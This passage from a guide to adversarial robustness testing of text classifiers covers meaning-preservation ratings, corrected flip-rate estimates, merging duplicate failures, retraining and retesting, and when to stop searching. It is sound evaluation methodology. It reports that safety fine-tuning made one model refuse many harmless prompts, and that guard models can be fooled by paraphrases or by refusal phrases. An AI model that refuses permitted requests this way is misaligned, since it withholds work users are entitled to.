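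Plain-language descriptions might narrow it, because experts would not need part-of-speech tags. Experts would still have to think of each idea, but they could write "mentions an official source," have a language model make the edits, and see the effect on hundreds of answers.

Some results suggest that people's ideas can work well. Researchers knew about length bias before BiasScope, and rewriting answers to trigger only that bias raised the errors of the Llama and Mistral judges by 32 points, compared with 21 for the mixture of biases. Wang and colleagues broadened the program's discovery about unsourced quotations to "specific hallucinated details". Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but the LLM judge chose the altered answer only 16% of the time.

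## Checking, repairing and retesting after a search

A search produces a list of edits that changed a classifier's answers. Some of these edits will also have changed the text's meaning, and some of the flip rates will be too high because the search kept whatever scored best. Developers should check for both problems before retraining, since training on a faulty edit teaches the classifier a wrong label.

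### Whether the edits kept the meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) checked the edits of two programs that replace words with near-synonyms, TextFooler and one by Alzantot and colleagues. The researchers sampled 100 successful attacks for each combination of program and dataset and collected ten ratings of each attack. Raters said how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the other program's 2.70, both below the average of 4 that the researchers required.

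In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier then changed its label from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new text.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. The original version accepted a substitute word with a similarity score of 0.5 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. They raised this minimum to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole sentences, and rejected any edit where a grammar checker found a new error. They chose both similarity minimums by asking people which edits kept the meaning.

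| Texts | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

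Most of the original successes therefore depended on edits that the strict limits ruled out. The lower figures may understate how fragile the classifiers are, because filtering by an automatic similarity score also removes some faithful edits, and the program still only replaces words. Some surviving edits were tiny, such as changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which flipped a negative prediction to positive.

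Loose limits can also make one search method look better than another. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for their older method. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict limits to both, the older method succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), although it needed far more queries.

Other studies also found low ratings. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people gave several word-replacement programs an average of 2.11 out of 4 for preserving meaning, and the best program scored 2.67. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that people tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning, whichever program had chosen it.

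*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported a more favourable result. The labels people gave to original and edited film-review sentences agreed 92% of the time. Both results can be true, because an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label, and this comparison tested only the label.

### What a sound rating procedure needs

The raters should be independent of the search, because someone who has just spent ten minutes looking for an edit that flips the classifier's answer has a reason to accept a doubtful one. Edits written by people need this check as much as edits generated by a program, as the 2021 experiment by Mozes and colleagues showed. It also helps to hide from raters whether an edit flipped the answer.

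Raters need to see the original beside the edit, preferably with the differences highlighted, and should be asked whether the changes preserve the meaning. Morris and colleagues warn against a ready-made survey form that asks how similar two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words.

Raters need to check the correct label separately, seeing only the edited text. A faithful rewording usually keeps its label, but if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning and may change the correct label.

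One rater per edit is not enough, because raters often disagree. In the 2020 study, on average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer for a given edit. Morris and colleagues also recommend mixing in easy pairs with known answers to identify careless raters.

Researchers should set the pass mark before they see any ratings, so that they can't choose one that gives the number of failures they hoped for. For a rule, raters should judge a random sample of its flips, because edits that damage a sentence may be the most likely to flip the prediction. If 45 of 50 sampled flips pass, the true share of valid flips is probably between 79% and 96%.

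### Recounting flips on fresh data

Even a valid rule may have a misleading flip rate. Take Rule A from the earlier example, which flipped 20 of 1,000 correct predictions. If the developer chose the rule before looking at these texts, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible long-run rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of predictions (1,000), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 2.2% plus or minus 0.9 points, or about 1.3% to 3.1%. A service that correctly labels 100,000 messages a day would therefore make between 1,300 and 3,100 new mistakes a day if every user adopted the wording. With 80 flips in 4,000 predictions, the observed rate is still 2%, but the interval narrows to between 1.6% and 2.5%.

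The formula doesn't work if a program chose the rule because it flipped the most predictions on the same texts. As in the 2018 experiment, luck inflates the winning rule's rate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If a program tries 100 independent rules that each flip 2% of predictions in the long run, the luckiest will typically flip 3.1% on a sample of 1,000 texts, then fall back to around 2% on new ones.

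*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 test questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the selection bias in the reported gain on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points because the sample was small.

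Scoring a search's winner on the same data used to choose it can reverse a decision about whether the search helped. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, chose the best of several prompts for eleven language models on maths and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference score. Some of that gap arose because the reference blends several prompts instead of using the winner alone. In one set of 44 comparisons, the inflated score correctly showed whether the search had improved on the default prompt in only 15.

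A developer can avoid most of this by splitting the texts into two parts before the search, finding rules on the first part and checking each final rule once on the second. Near-copies of a text should go into the same part. If someone changes a rule after seeing its result on the second part, they need new texts to check it again.

### Why near-duplicates need merging

A long list of failures may have only a few causes. Software testers face the same problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see which ones crash it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) explains that many crashing inputs can trigger the same bug, so the tool that causes the most crashes may not find the most bugs.

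*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) describes a way to merge duplicate crash reports. One researcher grouped the reports by their underlying defect, a second checked the groups, and the two discussed any disagreements. The paper also measures repetition as the chance that two randomly chosen reports have the same cause.

Suppose a tester finds 20 failing sentences with four causes, which account for 15, 3, 1 and 1 of them. Two of these sentences picked at random have a 57% chance of sharing a cause, because 108 of the 190 possible pairs do. Reporting "20 failures" would make this tester look five times as productive as one who found the same four causes and recorded one example of each.

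The cause of a classifier's failure is hard to identify because a wrong label comes with no error message. A practical test for a shared cause is whether one rule reproduces several of the failures. Developers should merge those failures only to count distinct faults. When they measure a rule's flip rate, they should keep every text from actual users, including repeats, because each one can produce a mistake.

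### Retraining on the rules a search found

Ribeiro and colleagues tried to repair their two models with the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted. Four of these rules were for picture questions and 16 were for film reviews. The researchers applied the rules to the training texts, added the edited copies to the originals and retrained each model. They then applied the same rules to validation texts that the model had answered correctly.

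| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions flipped before retraining | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Predictions flipped after retraining | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Errors on unedited texts before retraining | 44.4% | 22.1% |
| Errors on unedited texts after retraining | 45.7% | 21.3% |

Retraining removed 89% of the flips on picture questions and 73% on film reviews. Ordinary errors changed slightly, by no more than when the researchers retrained with different random starting points.

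This is good evidence that the models learned to handle these particular edits. But the researchers tested only the rules they had trained on, using the same validation data the program had used to find them. They did not search the repaired models for new rules. For example, a model that has learned to treat "colour" like "color" might still fail on "grey".

Morris and colleagues did run new attacks after retraining, with much less encouraging results. They added 7,382 of TextFooler's edits to one copy of a film-review training set and 825 edits from the strict version to another, then trained five models on each and attacked them all. The retrained models were not significantly harder to fool than models trained on the original data, and training on TextFooler's edits slightly lowered accuracy.

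The type of edit may explain part of the difference. A rule makes the same change every time, so a model can learn it from examples, while TextFooler can choose new words for each text. The retraining results also varied a lot between runs. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's developers, who had reported an improvement, may have trained only one model and got a lucky result.

### Searching again after each repair

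In AdaTest, the user repairs a classifier by retraining it on the tests it failed, mixed with an equal amount of the original training data to preserve what it had already learned. After each repair, the user searches for failures in the new version, adds them to the tests and retrains again.

Retesting proved necessary when Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment classifier on neutral statements about immigration that another classifier had labelled negative, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". The retrained classifier often labelled statements about immigration neutral even when they expressed clear opposition, as in "I oppose the Muslim ban" and "I am against all deportations". It had learned to predict the label from the topic. The next round of testing exposed the mistake, and training on both kinds of statement corrected it.

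To measure the benefit, the researchers repaired a sentiment classifier and a classifier that detects duplicate questions. They used CheckList's tests and counted a topic as failed if the classifier got more than 20% of the tests wrong. Before the repairs, the sentiment classifier failed 11 of 39 topics and the duplicate-question classifier failed 22 of 53.

One experiment compared two sources of training data for six failing topics in each task. The first was 50 examples from CheckList's templates, and the second was AdaTest, which started with five examples and continued until new failures became hard to find. AdaTest took an average of 3.8 rounds and 56 tests per topic for sentiment, and 2.8 rounds and 42 tests for duplicate questions.

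In the vast majority of cases, AdaTest's data fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any. The template data often broke topics that the classifier had passed. Data from AdaTest's first round alone also tended to break topics, so the repeated searches must have contributed to the result, along with the greater variety of AdaTest's sentences.

The table shows accuracy after training on all six topics.

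| | Before repair | Template data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary test | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, harder outside test | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary test | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder outside test | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The template data lowered accuracy on duplicate questions by less than one point on the ordinary test and by 11.5 points on the harder one, which uses pairs of sentences with scrambled words. A developer who checked only the ordinary test would have missed most of the damage.

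AdaTest used about as many examples as the templates, but it needed several rounds of human attention, so the comparison does not show which method repairs more per hour. Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that their tests may have missed some new faults.

One member of the software team building a task detector spent about three hours on the loop of testing and repair. Teaching the classifier that "the experiment will be run next week" describes a task made it treat "the event will be attended by the dean" as one too, and the next round fixed this. On two datasets from new sources, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 51.4 to 77.3 and from 54.4 to 76.5. The team's earlier repair, which used examples from GPT-3 without the loop, had reached 65.6 and 66.0.

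### Repairs that create other mistakes

A repair can improve a classifier's test results but make it worse on the data it was built to classify. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained hate speech classifiers on HateCheck, a collection of tests for specific abilities. The classifiers improved even on test categories left out of training, but they got worse on ordinary hate speech data.

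Language models can overcorrect in a similar way. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on attack prompts cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 11.5% to 2–3%. But the model's refusal rate also rose, from 20–22% to 74–84% on harmless prompts that resembled attacks and from 4.5% to at least 32% on plain harmless prompts.

The number of flips alone is not enough to judge whether a repair has worked. Pinneri and Louizos retrained their six guard models to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the models became more consistent partly by rating everything as safer, and accuracy fell. A more cautious target reduced the average flip rate by 45% to 81% and raised accuracy for five of the six models.

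Even with the better target, the repair did not fully carry over to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. On these styles, flips among replies confidently rated safe became more common in three of the six models, rising from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian.

Changing how flips are grouped can also make a model look repaired. Pinneri and Louizos adjusted the confidence scores of some models without retraining them, and flips among ShieldGemma's ambiguous replies dropped from 50% to 3%. The adjustment cannot move any score across the 0.5 cut-off, so every label stayed the same and replies only moved between confidence bands.

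A better retest includes cases that the repair did not cover. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes guard models that treat refusal phrases as a sign that a reply is safe. The researchers weakened the parts of each model most associated with this reliance, using replies that began with such phrases. They then confirmed that the repair also worked when the phrases came later in the reply, and on a dataset they had not used. Developers can also time a new search, as Redwood did. Its contractors took about twice as long to find failures in the hardened classifier.

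### When to stop searching

If a random sample of texts reveals no new kind of failure, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on how common such failures could still be. If a share p of all texts would reveal one, the chance of seeing none in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 150 texts with nothing new, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below 2%. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations, and notes that it assumes a sample size fixed in advance and a steady mix of cases.

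When a search is still finding failures, *STADS* (2018) recommends using Alan Turing's method to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The tester divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If six kinds have each appeared once in 200 tests, the chance is about 3%, and the tester should expect to run about 33 more tests to find a new kind.

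Both estimates apply only to the tester's current search method. A program that swaps words may stop finding new failures while the classifier still fails on rearranged sentences. When the estimate becomes small, it is worth trying a different kind of edit before stopping.

### A procedure for dividing the work

1. **People set the terms.** They choose texts that resemble real use, decide which mistakes matter most, put some texts aside for the recount, and fix the pass mark for meaning and the lowest flip rate worth repairing.
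2. **The program searches.** It generates edits, queries the classifier, repeats queries if the answers vary, and turns successful edits into rules.
3. **People look for what it missed.** They read the program's list first, then try edits outside its reach, such as rearranging a sentence or using knowledge of how a particular group writes.
4. **Independent raters check the meaning**, with the original beside each edit. They check the correct label separately.
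5. **The program recounts.** It applies each accepted rule to the reserved texts and reports the flip rate with its interval. People merge rules that have the same cause.
6. **People choose the repairs.** They consider how many users write that way and how much harm each mistake does, and look for the cause in the training data.
7. **Developers retrain and retest.** The program reruns the old rules on new texts, an ordinary test set, and examples that resemble the repaired ones but need the opposite label. It then searches the new version from the beginning.
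8. **People decide when to stop.** They can stop when searches with at least two kinds of edit find no valid rule above the chosen flip rate and the ordinary test shows no new damage. If time runs out first, they should list the remaining rules and their flip rates for whoever decides on deployment.
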